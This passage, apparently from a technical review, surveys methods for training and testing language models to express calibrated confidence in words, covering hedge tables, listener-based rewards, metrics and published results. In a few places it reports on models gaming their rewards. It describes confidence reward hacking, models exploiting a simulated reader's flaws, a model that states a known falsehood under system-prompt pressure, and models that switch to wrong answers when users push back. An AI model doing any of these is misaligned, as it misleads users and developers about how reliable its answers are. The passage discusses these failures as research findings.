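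To score a whole model, they sorted its answers into ten bands by confidence and gave each band equal weight. A model that is always firm scores about 0.5, because a firm answer's faithfulness equals the model's confidence in it, which averages 0.5 across the bands. The five GPT and Gemini models they tested scored 0.52 to 0.57 with an ordinary prompt. Telling the models to hedge when unsure raised the best score to 0.70.

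However, scores above 0.5 are easy to misread. A model that worded every answer as a toss-up would have an average gap of 0.25 and score about 0.75, higher than any model in the study, even though readers could not tell from its wording which answers it was more sure of. A good score is evidence of an honest tone only if the model also varies its wording with its confidence.

The formula could serve as a training reward. Its target is a probability rather than a right-or-wrong outcome, so the model gets the highest reward by matching it exactly. The formula would have to be combined with a reward for correctness, as in the method of Liu and colleagues.

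### Choosing hedges from a table

The most direct way to build tone is to fix a table of hedges and teach the model to follow it. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, did this without a reward, in a method called Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT):

1. Sample ten answers to each question from the model.
2. Estimate the confidence of each answer from how many of the others contradict it.
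3. Look up the matching hedge. "Possible" covers confidences from 0.4 to 0.55, "likely" from 0.55 to 0.7, "very likely" from 0.8 to 0.9 and "certain" everything above 0.9.
4. Have another language model work the hedge into the answer, or add it as a separate sentence at the end.
5. Fine-tune the original model on the hedged answers.

The researchers applied this method, which needs no answer key, to three open models, using 5,654 questions from PopQA. These are the faithfulness scores on other PopQA questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5 as the judge:

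| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt asking for hedges | FUT, hedge worked in | FUT, hedge at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

The larger OLMo model did almost as well on two question sets it was not trained on, scoring 0.76 and 0.77 with the hedge worked in. Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points, depending on the question set and the style of hedge.

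The model scored 0.78 on PopQA, only just above the 0.75 it would have scored by calling everything a toss-up. But its answers ranged from "impossible" to "certain", and assigning the same mix of hedges at random would have scored roughly 0.63. Much of the improvement therefore came from matching the hedges to the right answers.

The wording itself is less convincing. FUT labels an answer "impossible" when the model's confidence is 0.1 or lower and "almost impossible" up to 0.2. More than half of the larger OLMo model's PopQA answers got one of these labels. Its answer to who directed a film called *Two of Us* was "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us." Elsley was the model's top candidate, but the sentence reads like a denial, even though the probability behind it is right. A person with the same confidence would more naturally say "I don't know, though it might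 be Bryan Elsley."

The faithfulness score can't reveal this problem, because GPT-5 converted hedges back into numbers using examples from the same table. When Eikema and colleagues replaced the hedges with another set, including "maybe" and "good chance", the score was 0.80, but they had also updated GPT-5's examples. This result shows that a model can learn either vocabulary, but not whether people understand both equally well. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), which examines how models communicate risk, criticizes such evaluations more broadly for usually testing hedging, stated confidence and withheld answers separately, often on few models.

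### Allowing for disagreement between readers

A table with one number per phrase leaves out any differences in how readers interpret the phrase. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) instead give each phrase a distribution, described by the average probability that readers perceive and how closely they agree.

Suppose readers take each of two phrases to mean a probability of 0.7 on average. For the first, their estimates have a standard deviation of 0.1, so most fall between 0.6 and 0.8. For the second, the standard deviation is 0.26, so some readers take the phrase to mean near-certainty and others take it to mean doubt. The first phrase is much safer to use, but a table of averages would not show the difference.

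Their method, RALC, rewrites a finished reply without changing the model:

1. Estimate the confidence in the reply from its wording, from the probabilities of its words or from agreement between 20 samples.
2. Correct the average with a curve fitted to answers that a program has already marked right or wrong.
3. Find the five phrases whose distributions best match the corrected one.
4. Give those phrases to a second language model, which rewrites the reply.

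To build the list of phrases, a language model added each one to 20 sentences that nobody could check, such as "The neighbour is home." Three small language models then each rated how confident every sentence sounded three times, giving up to 180 ratings per phrase.

The researchers tested RALC with five models on three sets of questions. When it started from agreement between samples, RALC reduced the calibration error of the wording by 50% on MMLU, 59% on SQuAD 2.0 and 45% on TruthfulQA. It still reduced the error by 30–62% when they fitted the curve in step 2 to one question set and used it on another. Giving the second model the target distribution without any suggested phrases worked less well, so a list of phrases helps even a capable model.

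The same three small models that rated the phrases also judged the rewritten replies. Their ratings correlated at about 0.85 with human ratings on a separate benchmark, which is good evidence that they rank phrases much as people do. But a judge can rank phrases correctly and still rate them all too high or too low, and calibration error depends on the actual ratings. Yeh and colleagues also propose a score for how much a reply would surprise its readers once they learned the truth. The score is highest when readers agree that a reply expresses high confidence and the answer is wrong. They call this faithfulness, but unlike Yona's measure, it compares the wording with the facts. They warn against using it as a training objective.

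### Rewarding the effect on a listener

A developer can base the reward on how a listener reacts instead of giving each phrase a value in advance. This covers the many signals of confidence that no table lists, such as a brusque tone, a lot of detail or a personal anecdote.

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, simulated the listener with Mistral 7B, a small open model. A speaker model wrote ten replies to each of 10,000 trivia questions. A program removed the answer itself from each reply, so that the listener would judge the wording and not its own knowledge. The listener then accepted or rejected the reply. The researchers ranked the outcomes in this order:

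1. The answer is right and the listener accepts it, or it is wrong and the listener rejects it.
2. The answer is right and the listener rejects it.
3. The answer is wrong and the listener accepts it.

They turned the ranking into about 14,000 pairs of better and worse replies, and trained the speaker on them with DPO. In this table, the listener's probability of accepting a reply serves as the confidence:

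| Speaker | AUROC, before and after | ECE, before and after | Withheld answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.54, 0.74 | 0.15, 0.12 | 1%, 25% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57, 0.72 | 0.19, 0.12 | 13%, 35% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.53, 0.80 | 0.27, 0.14 | 13%, 33% |

Before training, the listener could hardly distinguish right answers from wrong ones by tone. Training the same speakers to prefer right answers, without a listener, raised AUROC to only 0.58–0.65. The rise in withheld answers was unplanned, since every training example contained an answer. The models mostly withheld answers to questions they had been getting wrong.

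The trained speaker also picked up habits that readers might dislike. When asked in which month Pearl Harbor was attacked, it replied "December", gave its confidence as 100% and added "Pearl Harbor. Duh." Stengel-Eskin and colleagues acknowledge that people may find this tone rude.

Another weakness is that a wrong answer in a doubtful tone ties for the top rank with a right answer in a firm one, whereas Schulman's scheme always ranks the right answer higher. A model trained for longer on this ranking could learn to give wrong answers and sound unsure even when it could answer correctly, which is confidence reward hacking in words instead of numbers. In these experiments, which lasted at most 250 steps, the accuracy of attempted answers stayed about the same.

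Accepting or rejecting a single answer suits trivia better than long replies. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) had a reader forecast the answer to a related question after reading a whole paragraph, and scored the forecast. In their example, a doctor reads a note that gives a 75% likelihood of deconditioning (a loss of fitness through inactivity) and a 25% likelihood of asthma. The doctor can decide to screen the patient before prescribing physical therapy. A note that confidently named the wrong condition would have led to the wrong treatment.

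They trained Llama 2 7B in two stages. In the first, the model wrote many paragraphs on the same subject, and a stronger model summarized them into one, with a confidence for each claim based on how often it appeared. Fine-tuning on these summaries taught the model to write paragraphs that contain statements of confidence. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewarded each paragraph by:

ln(probability that the reader gives to the right answer)

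This is the logarithmic rule applied to the reader's forecast instead of the model's own number. If a paragraph about Toledo District leads the reader to give Punta Gorda, the correct answer, a 60% chance, the reward is −0.51. If it leads the reader to give Belmopan 95% and Punta Gorda 5%, the reward is −3.00. The model doesn't need a definition of "probably", because the reward depends on how the reader interprets the word.

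Asking people for a forecast at every training step would be too slow, so small language models stood in for readers. One listed the possible answers in the paragraph and another gave each a probability. Training added a penalty if the probabilities didn't add up to 1. Band and colleagues then tested the finished model with human readers, who were told to ignore their own knowledge. These readers' forecasts were much better calibrated than those of people who read paragraphs from a model trained only for accuracy, and at least as accurate. With simulated readers, the benefit extended to science and biomedical questions and to biographies, a task the model had not been trained on.

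The reward favors numbers over words, because "60%" conveys a forecast more exactly than "probably". Many of the model's sentences contained percentages, such as "I estimate with 75% confidence that he has worked as a chief designer". The researchers point out that such statements leave the reader little to interpret. Their human test is therefore strong evidence that people can use a paragraph with percentages, but weaker evidence that the model learned what people mean by "fairly sure".

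Eikema and colleagues instead object to this whole approach because a reward based on correct answers can change the model's beliefs as well as how it expresses them. FUT is meant to leave the beliefs unchanged, including wrong ones.

### Giving a less specific answer

People who are unsure of a date often give the decade instead, without hedging. Suppose a model is asked when a school opened and answers 1964 in eight of twenty samples, 1962 in five, 1967 in four and 1971 in three. Only 40% of the samples support "It opened in 1964", but 85% support "It opened in the 1960s", so the model can state the decade firmly and still be honest.

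Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, turned this habit into a procedure. They sampled 100 answers to each question from Llama 3 8B and grouped them by meaning. Starting from the most common answer, a program added the groups closest to it one at a time, and GPT-4o wrote a sentence for each larger set that covered all its answers. The program put closeness ahead of frequency because a set such as "1964 or 1971, but not 1967" is hard to describe naturally.

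To decide how large a set to use, the researchers marked the sentences for half of the questions and picked the share of samples that a sentence must cover to keep errors below a chosen limit. A statistical test then guarantees, with high probability, that the error rate on similar questions will stay below that limit. On the other half of the questions, accuracy was within the guaranteed range and close to its lower end, so the sentences were not much vaguer than necessary. Telling Llama to be less specific didn't work as well. It tended to replace names with "someone" or "something", whatever level of certainty the researchers asked for.

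The guarantee applies to the average over many questions, not to each answer, and it holds only for questions like those used to set the limit. It also doesn't ensure that the answer is still useful. The researchers fine-tuned a model to rewrite claims at a requested level of certainty. Given the claim that Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994, it produced "in the year 1994" at a middling level, which sensibly drops the day and month. At a higher level, it wrote that he was born "on a day that is not a typical or common birthdate", which gives the reader no useful information.

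If a model gives a vague answer such as "in the 1960s", readers also can't tell whether it was unsure of the year or left the year out as unnecessary detail, and they don't learn that 1964 was its best guess. "In the 1960s, possibly 1964" would convey both the uncertainty and the best guess. A training reward would have to depend on precision as well as truth, or the model would learn to always choose safer, vaguer answers such as "in the twentieth century".

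### How people respond to hedged wording

All of these methods assume that readers act differently depending on how sure an answer sounds. Earlier experiments broadly support this. *U-Lens* (2026), a study of how people manage doubt about long replies, lists findings that expressions of uncertainty affect how much people trust, rely on and agree with a model, and how well they do at a task. According to Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, Kim and colleagues (2024) found that first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but", reduced overreliance on a model's answers.

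In the LACIE study, five people decided whether to accept answers to trivia questions that they couldn't answer themselves. They accepted 32 of the original model's 42 wrong replies, but only 17 of the trained model's 41. They accepted almost as many right answers from the trained model (30) as from the original (31). The fall in accepted errors is large for such a small test, though some of it may come from replies that said "I don't know", which readers don't have to interpret.

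Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, ran a much larger experiment on explanations. Each of 800 people saw a picture and a description of a social situation, together with a model's judgement of whether the behaviour was acceptable and its reasoning. Some explanations were sound. Others left out a step, contradicted themselves or contained an invented detail. The researchers varied the tone separately, with words such as "might" and "perhaps" in the hedged version and "definitely" and "it is evident that" in the confident one. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, and rated their agreement and trust from 1 to 7:

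| Tone | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

The confident tone made people less likely to report an error, even after the researchers controlled for the type of error and the difficulty of the situation. The difference between hedged and neutral wording could be due to chance. On this evidence, removing unjustified uses of "definitely" may do more good than adding "perhaps". The first column appears to include sound explanations, so it mixes real detections with false alarms.

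Tone had no clear effect on agreement or trust, so a developer who only surveyed users about their trust would have missed the change in how they read. People who reported an error in a flawed explanation gave the model an average trust rating of 1.99, while those who reported none gave it 3.12, close to the 3.23 for sound explanations. The experiment did not assign people to notice or miss errors, so those who already trusted the model may have looked less closely.

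These results come from moral judgements, which have no answer key, and participants were explicitly asked to look for errors. Someone reading a chatbot's reply during other work may pay less attention to a hedge, or may rely on the hedge more because they have no time to check the reasoning.

### Simulated readers and real ones

All of these approaches except the conformal method used a language model in place of a human reader during training or testing. This is inexpensive and, as the comparisons with human ratings show, fairly accurate for common phrases. The simulated reader's errors matter more in training than in these comparisons, because the model being trained will learn to exploit them. If the simulated reader treats a long backstory as a sign of knowledge, the model learns to add backstories to its answers when acceptance would be rewarded, though real people might find them suspicious.

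Simulated readers also lack the prior knowledge and the experience with a model that affect real readers. Stengel-Eskin et al. and Band et al. both told their readers to ignore what they already knew, and the LACIE analysis excluded questions that people could answer themselves. Outside an experiment, a reader who knew something about Belize would combine that knowledge with the model's tone. And if a chatbot's "likely" is wrong half the time, regular users will start to discount it, and a fixed table of how people interpret such words will no longer describe them.

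A check with real readers at the end of training, like those for LACIE and Band's method, can reveal such problems but can't prevent them. A developer could instead ask people to interpret the model's sentences at intervals during training and use their readings to update the simulated reader, much as researchers update probes to keep a model from evading them. The most useful readings would be of sentences whose wording became more common during training, because if the model is exploiting a weakness in the simulated reader, those sentences probably show it.

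### Words or numbers

Numbers avoid much of this difficulty because they are more precise and less ambiguous than words. A program can also compare them with a threshold. They are no harder for a model to learn. Eikema and colleagues trained a version of their larger model to predict its confidence as a number, and its faithfulness on PopQA was 0.81, compared with 0.78 for the version that used words. Part of this small lead may come from the scoring, which didn't have to convert a hedge back into a number.

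One argument for using words is that people reason poorly with numerical probabilities, according to evidence cited by Yeh and colleagues. Yona and colleagues add that a sentence, unlike a number, can explain where the doubt comes from. A reader who sees "I know the country but I'm mixing up two towns" knows what to look up. Numbers can also be ambiguous. Jiang and colleagues point out that "I think there is an 80% chance" could describe the model's confidence or how often such answers are right, and the two can differ widely in a badly calibrated model. A figure such as 83% may also suggest more precision than the underlying estimate supports.

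Whether to use a number or a hedge also depends on the setting. A percentage after every sentence would clutter an ordinary conversation, but a doctor choosing between two treatments may need a number. Duan and colleagues note that hedges mean different things in different fields and cultures, so a service with users in many countries has more reason to use numbers.

A developer can train a model to state its confidence as a number, which a proper scoring rule can reward directly, and then use a separate step to turn that number into words or print both, as in "probably (about 60%)". Keeping the number also lets the developer adapt the words to the reader. Someone who takes "likely" to mean 80% could see a different phrase from someone who takes it to mean 60%. Eikema and colleagues suggest using a personal table that matches phrases to probabilities for each reader, but they have not tested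 it.

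## Testing whether tone tracks correctness

After training, a developer needs to check whether the model's firm answers are more reliable than its tentative ones. The average reward is a poor guide, because the model may have found a loophole in it. A better test is to ask questions that were not in the training data and record the tone and correctness of each reply. The developer can then calculate several measures, but most of them can look good even when the model's tone is useless to a reader.

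### A test of 100 questions

Suppose a model replies to 100 short factual questions. It answers 40 firmly and gets 36 right, answers 40 tentatively and gets 28 right, and says "I don't know" to the other 20. When the tester asks for its best guess on those 20, it gets 4 right. The table compares this model with a version that gives all 100 answers firmly. The last row uses the repaired version of Schulman's scheme, which gives +1 for a firm right answer, +0.5 for a tentative right answer, 0 for "I don't know", −0.5 for a tentative wrong answer and −4 for a firm wrong answer.

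| Measure | Three tones | Everything firm |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 64% | 68% |
| Wrong | 16% | 32% |
| Withheld | 20% | 0% |
| Errors among answers given | 20% | 32% |
| Errors among firm answers | 10% | 32% |
| Errors among tentative answers | 30% | – |
| Total reward | 28 | −60 |

The 40 firm answers score 36 − (4 × 4) = 20, and the 40 tentative ones score 14 − 6 = 8. If the model answers everything firmly, it scores 68 − (32 × 4) = −60. Ranking by accuracy would put the all-firm version first, although it makes twice as many errors and gets only four more answers right.

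Most of the improvement in reward comes from withholding. If the model withheld the same 20 answers but gave the other 80 firmly, it would earn 64 − 64 = 0, so withholding adds 60 and hedging adds the remaining 28. A positive total doesn't prove that the hedges carry information, because a model that hedged all 100 answers would earn 34 − 16 = 18.

A model can lower the error rate among the answers it gives by answering only the easiest questions, so a tester should also report the share of answers withheld. That share doesn't show whether the model was right to withhold them, so the tester asks for its best guesses to those questions. In this example, 20% of the guesses are right, well below the 50% at which these rewards start to favour a tentative answer over none.

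The most direct way to test whether tone tracks correctness is to compare the error rates of firm and tentative answers, which here are 10% and 30%. Under these rewards, a firm answer should have at least an 87.5% chance of being right, and 90% of the model's firm answers are. But that figure comes from only 40 firm answers, four of them wrong, so the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 23%. The test is therefore too small to show that the model meets the standard. With 1,000 firm answers and the same error rate, the range would narrow to about 8% to 12%.

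### What calibration measures miss

If the model's answers also include stated probabilities, the tester can calculate expected calibration error (ECE), AUROC and the Brier score. Suppose three models give the same 100 answers, 68 of them right, but with different stated confidences. Model A gives 90%, 70% and 20% for the three groups in the example. Model B gives 68% every time. Model C gives 99% for each right answer and 98% for each wrong one.

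| Model | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 90%, 70% or 20% | 0 | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| B: always 68% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| C: 99% or 98% | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 |

Model B has a perfect ECE because its confidence in every answer equals its average accuracy. That confidence is the same for right and wrong answers, so it can't help a reader decide which ones to check, and the model's AUROC is 0.5. Model C has a perfect AUROC, which depends only on the order of the confidences, but a reader who took the numbers at face value would trust every wrong answer.

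In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) consider AUROC less useful for deployment than calibration, because AUROC doesn't depend on whether the confidence numbers are meaningful. But AUROC may be more useful to a developer who can adjust those numbers after training. A simple conversion table could turn Model C's 98% into a low confidence, but no table could make Model B's confidence informative.

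The Brier score ranks these three models sensibly, but it also depends on how often a model is right. A model that got 95% of its answers right and always stated 95% confidence would score 0.05, better than Model A, even though it never varied its confidence. Brier scores are therefore easiest to compare between models that are about equally accurate.

ECE also depends on how the tester groups the answers. Suppose a model states 61% for half of its answers and gets 40% of those right, and states 69% for the other half and gets 90% right. In a single group from 60% to 70%, both average confidence and accuracy are 65%, so the ECE is 0. Splitting the group at 65% raises the ECE to 0.21.

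Withholding affects AUROC too. Model A's score of 0.79 covers all 100 questions, including its best guesses on the 20 it withheld. If the tester used only the 80 answers the model gave, AUROC would fall to 0.66, because the model had already removed the answers that were easiest to recognize as doubtful. Training could therefore lower a model's AUROC on the answers it gives just by teaching it to withhold the doubtful ones.

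### Tone in ordinary replies

*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) measured the hedges that models use without being asked, whereas most calibration tests have the model state its confidence as a number. The researchers tested five open models, including Google's Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, on 142 factual questions, each in a complete form and a form with its main subject removed. For example, a question about the tribe that Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Two of the researchers marked the replies for correctness and tone after the team had registered its hypotheses.

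Of the wrong answers, 75.3% carried no hedge. The figure ranged from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so the hedges did carry some information, but the models used them too rarely to separate right answers from wrong ones. AUROC was 0.56. When an answer is either hedged or not, AUROC follows directly from the two hedging rates:

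0.5 + ½ × (share of wrong answers hedged − share of right answers hedged)

The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.57. The researchers' slightly lower figure comes from a three-level scale that also includes emphatic wording such as "definitely". To reach 0.8, a model that hedged 10% of its right answers would have to hedge 70% of its wrong ones.

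The rewards in the 100-question example would favour a tentative tone for the unhedged answers, which were right about 60% of the time, and "I don't know" for the hedged answers, which were right 36% of the time. The incomplete questions are only part of the reason, since the published percentages imply that unhedged answers to complete questions were still wrong about 35% of the time.

Removing the subject of a question should have made the models much less sure. They asked for clarification or declined to answer on 33.7% of the incomplete questions. When they did answer, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, up from 39.1% for complete questions. But they hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions, compared with 22.3% for complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 5.7% of the answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing information or stated which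 subject the model had assumed.

The models got 57.4% of their answers to specialist questions wrong, compared with 34.0% for general questions, and the gap was at least 21 percentage points in every model. A test made up of general trivia would therefore make a model that people use for medical or legal questions look better than it is.

Some features of the study may have affected how much the models hedged. The researchers told them to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedging, and turned reasoning off or to its lowest setting. Fourteen questions also referred to multiple-choice options that the models couldn't see.

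At first, both raters agreed in marking many replies that asked for clarification as wrong answers. The researchers later reclassified 247 clarification requests and refusals as withheld answers. Agreement between raters is therefore weak evidence that the marks are right, and a tester should also check a sample against the written rules.

### Easy and hard questions

Models do better when asked to state their confidence as a number, but their calibration depends on how hard the questions are. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, following a preregistered plan. On average the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They tended to be overconfident on difficult logic questions and underconfident on easier sets, such as science trivia.

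Comparing question sets mixes differences in difficulty with differences in subject, so the researchers built a test called LifeEval that varies only difficulty. Each prompt gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, and the model predicts their age at death. The model also gives a probability that its prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the true age. US life tables give the actual probability for each prediction, so the researchers could compare it directly with the model's probability instead of counting right answers.

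For predictions within one year, the models stated 34.2% confidence on average, but the actual probability was 9.6%. They became underconfident as the task got easier. The table gives averages over all four ranges. Its last column shows the slope of overconfidence against difficulty, where 0 means confidence adjusts fully to difficulty and 1 means roughly that it doesn't adjust at all.

| Models | Actual probability | Stated confidence | ECE | Slope |
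|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five reasoning models | 54.2% | 53.5% | 0.037 | 0.17 |
| Six chat models | 52.8% | 66.5% | 0.150 | 0.73 |

Claude Haiku 3, a chat model, had a slope of 0.996, so its confidence barely changed whether its answer had to be within 1 year or 20 years of the correct one. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers, had a slope of 0.05.

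The two groups also differ in age and size, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap. LifeEval suits models that can calculate, because its probabilities follow from general facts about how long people live. A model can't use calculation to check whether it has correctly remembered a specific fact, such as the capital of Toledo District.

Models, like people, tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. The simplest explanation for both is that confidence tracks accuracy only loosely, so it changes less than accuracy does as questions get harder. A developer can therefore make a model look cautious by choosing an easy test, or exaggerate an improvement in calibration by switching to an easier one. Reporting confidence and accuracy separately for easy, medium and hard questions avoids this.

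### Reasoning models

Reasoning gives a model more opportunity to notice that it doesn't know something. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reported that two early reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, withheld more answers than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. But *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) found that training a model to reason doesn't by itself make its wording match its internal confidence.

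They tested seven models on mathematics, science, law and other reasoning tasks. Another language model rated the decisiveness of each step in the written reasoning, meaning how certain it would sound to a reader. The researchers then compared this with three estimates of the model's internal confidence:

- The first combines the model's internal activity with the probabilities of the words it chose, and carries some confidence over from earlier steps.
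- The second uses only the probabilities of the likeliest next words, which are more concentrated when the model is surer of what to write.
- The third keeps the reasoning up to a given step, has the model continue from there ten times, and counts how many continuations agree with the original step.

The third estimate deals with a problem that short answers don't have. If a model starts a long solution again from the beginning, it may take a different route, and then there is no matching step to compare. Keeping the earlier steps fixed makes the comparison possible. These are the averages for two of the models over five sets of questions, where a faithfulness of 1 is perfect:

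| | DeepSeek-R1 8B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 50% | 59% |
| Decisiveness | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Faithfulness, internal activity | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Faithfulness, word probabilities | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Faithfulness, agreement | 0.66 | 0.67 |

DeepSeek-R1 8B is ahead on the first two estimates and slightly behind on the third. The estimates disagree more on individual question sets. On HLE, a set of very hard expert questions, they put QwQ-32B's average confidence at 0.82, 0.61 and 0.70. Part of the disagreement comes from arbitrary choices of scale. For example, the second estimate divides a raw score by 8 and caps the result at 1, so a different divisor would change the faithfulness score even if the model stayed the same. A developer who trains a model to match one estimate should test it against another, in case the model has only learned the quirks of the first.

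Decisiveness fell on harder questions, but far less than accuracy. On AIME mathematics problems, DeepSeek-R1 8B got 63% right with a decisiveness of 0.83. On HLE questions, it got 6% right with a decisiveness of 0.68. The individual steps of a failed solution can be sound, so decisiveness needn't fall as far as accuracy. Even so, someone reading the reasoning on HLE would get little warning that the final answer was almost certainly wrong.

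Prompts designed to make ordinary models hedge more honestly mostly failed to help reasoning models, so a developer can't assume that an instruction tested on one kind of model will work on the other.

### After the user pushes back

A model that is well calibrated on its first answer may not stay that way when a user disagrees. Zhang and colleagues compared a probe with other confidence signals, calculating ECE separately for each turn of the conversation, before and after a message that tried to change the model's answer.

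For Llama 3.1 8B, they also estimated confidence from the probabilities of the words in the answer. By this measure, ECE rose by about 10 to 20 percentage points after the message, depending on the question set. The model switched from right answers to wrong ones far more often than the reverse. In nearly a quarter of the conversations where its confidence increased, it had switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

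The effect varied between models. On TriviaQA, the ECE of stated confidence nearly doubled for Llama, but rose only from 0.44 to 0.58 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.26 to 0.31 for Gemma 2 9B. These figures are a reason to run the same test on a newer model, but they can't be used to predict its result because they come from small, older models.

Pooling the turns of a conversation can hide poor calibration on individual turns. On TriviaQA, the ECE based on Llama's word probabilities was 0.06 on the first turn and 0.26 on the second, but only 0.09 when the researchers pooled all the turns before grouping the answers by confidence. Underconfident answers from one turn probably canceled out overconfident ones from another.

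Pressure can also come from a system prompt, the hidden instructions that a company gives a chatbot. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports results on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. Mythos 5.1 was less honest on it than other recent Claude models. For example, it was more likely to write that the moon landing was faked when a system prompt steered it that way. Its reasoning described the claim as false but the request as low-harm. A factual test with a neutral prompt would miss this, because the model would answer correctly.

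### What developers publish

Developers publish more about errors and withheld answers than about tone. In a September 2025 summary of their OpenAI research, Kalai and colleagues reported an earlier comparison similar to the SimpleQA one in their revised paper. GPT-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini had similar accuracy, at 22% and 24%, but their error rates were 26% and 75%. Even GPT-5-thinking-mini, which withheld an answer to 52% of questions, got 54% of the answers it gave wrong. The comparison didn't cover tone, so it doesn't show whether the model hedged those wrong answers.

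A year later, Anthropic measured Mythos 5.1 on AA-Omniscience, a test in which models answer questions on 41 topics from memory. Its net score, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, was 0.57. Its predecessor, Mythos 5, scored slightly higher, though within the margin of error, and every other Claude model scored lower. Mythos 5.1 withheld fewer answers than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

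A net score alone doesn't show that difference. A model would score 0.57 if it got 57% right and withheld the rest, or if it got 78.5% right and 21.5% wrong. Answering also raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, a threshold too low for many medical or legal uses. A breakdown like the one Anthropic published lets readers apply a larger penalty for errors if they need one.

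A hallucination rate without such a breakdown is harder to interpret. The Next Web (2026) reported that the rate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had fallen from 12.2% to 4.2%. The model could have answered more questions correctly, withheld more answers or both, and a reader would need its accuracy and the share of answers it withheld to tell which.

Calibration figures are rarer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that none reported calibration. They describe this as an illustration, not a complete survey. OpenAI's earlier GPT-4 report did document how RLHF affected the model's calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense propose that every benchmark result include a calibration score. Many tests already have an answer key, so a developer would only need to record the model's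 confidence too.

A test that scores short factual questions against an answer key would miss some faults in calibration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, for example, quotes Anthropic's system card for the November 2026 successor, which calls Mythos 5.2 "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". In exercises with teams of experts, the model overestimated the originality of small variations on existing work.

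These figures don't show how the developers rewarded the models. According to Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1, post-training aimed to produce an assistant that follows the values in the company's constitution, a published statement of how Claude should behave. The card gives no reward formula, and Mowshowitz found no meaningful difference in the training summary for version 5.2. Mythos 5.1 withholds fewer answers than Mythos 5, but outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic changed a reward, changed the training data or gave the model more knowledge. A released model's results are therefore weak evidence about whether confidence rewards work. Experiments that change only the reward provide better evidence.

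### Checks before trusting a trained model

A developer who has trained a model with a confidence reward can look for the most likely failures with four checks:

- Test subjects that were not in the training data, at several levels of difficulty. RLCR's calibration error was 0.03 on its familiar task but averaged 0.21 on unfamiliar ones. The error rate of firm answers should stay low in each subject, because a good average can hide a subject in which firm answers are often wrong.
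- Object to the model's answers, both when they are right and when they are wrong. The model should keep most of its right answers and become no surer of a wrong one. Objecting only to right answers isn't enough, because a model that never changed its mind would pass.
- Change the prompt while keeping the question the same. The tester can remove any instruction about confidence, add an ordinary system prompt or ask for a different format, and the model should stay about as sure as before. The tester can then remove a detail that the question needs, and the model should ask for it or become less sure.
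- Mix answerable questions with unanswerable ones and compare how often the model withholds an answer. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge*, did this with questions about invented animals, medicines and other things that don't exist. GPT-4 withheld 65.1% of its answers to unanswerable questions and 12.1% to answerable ones, while the base version of Llama 2 7B withheld about 7% of both. For each answerable question the model declines, the tester should also ask for its best guess.
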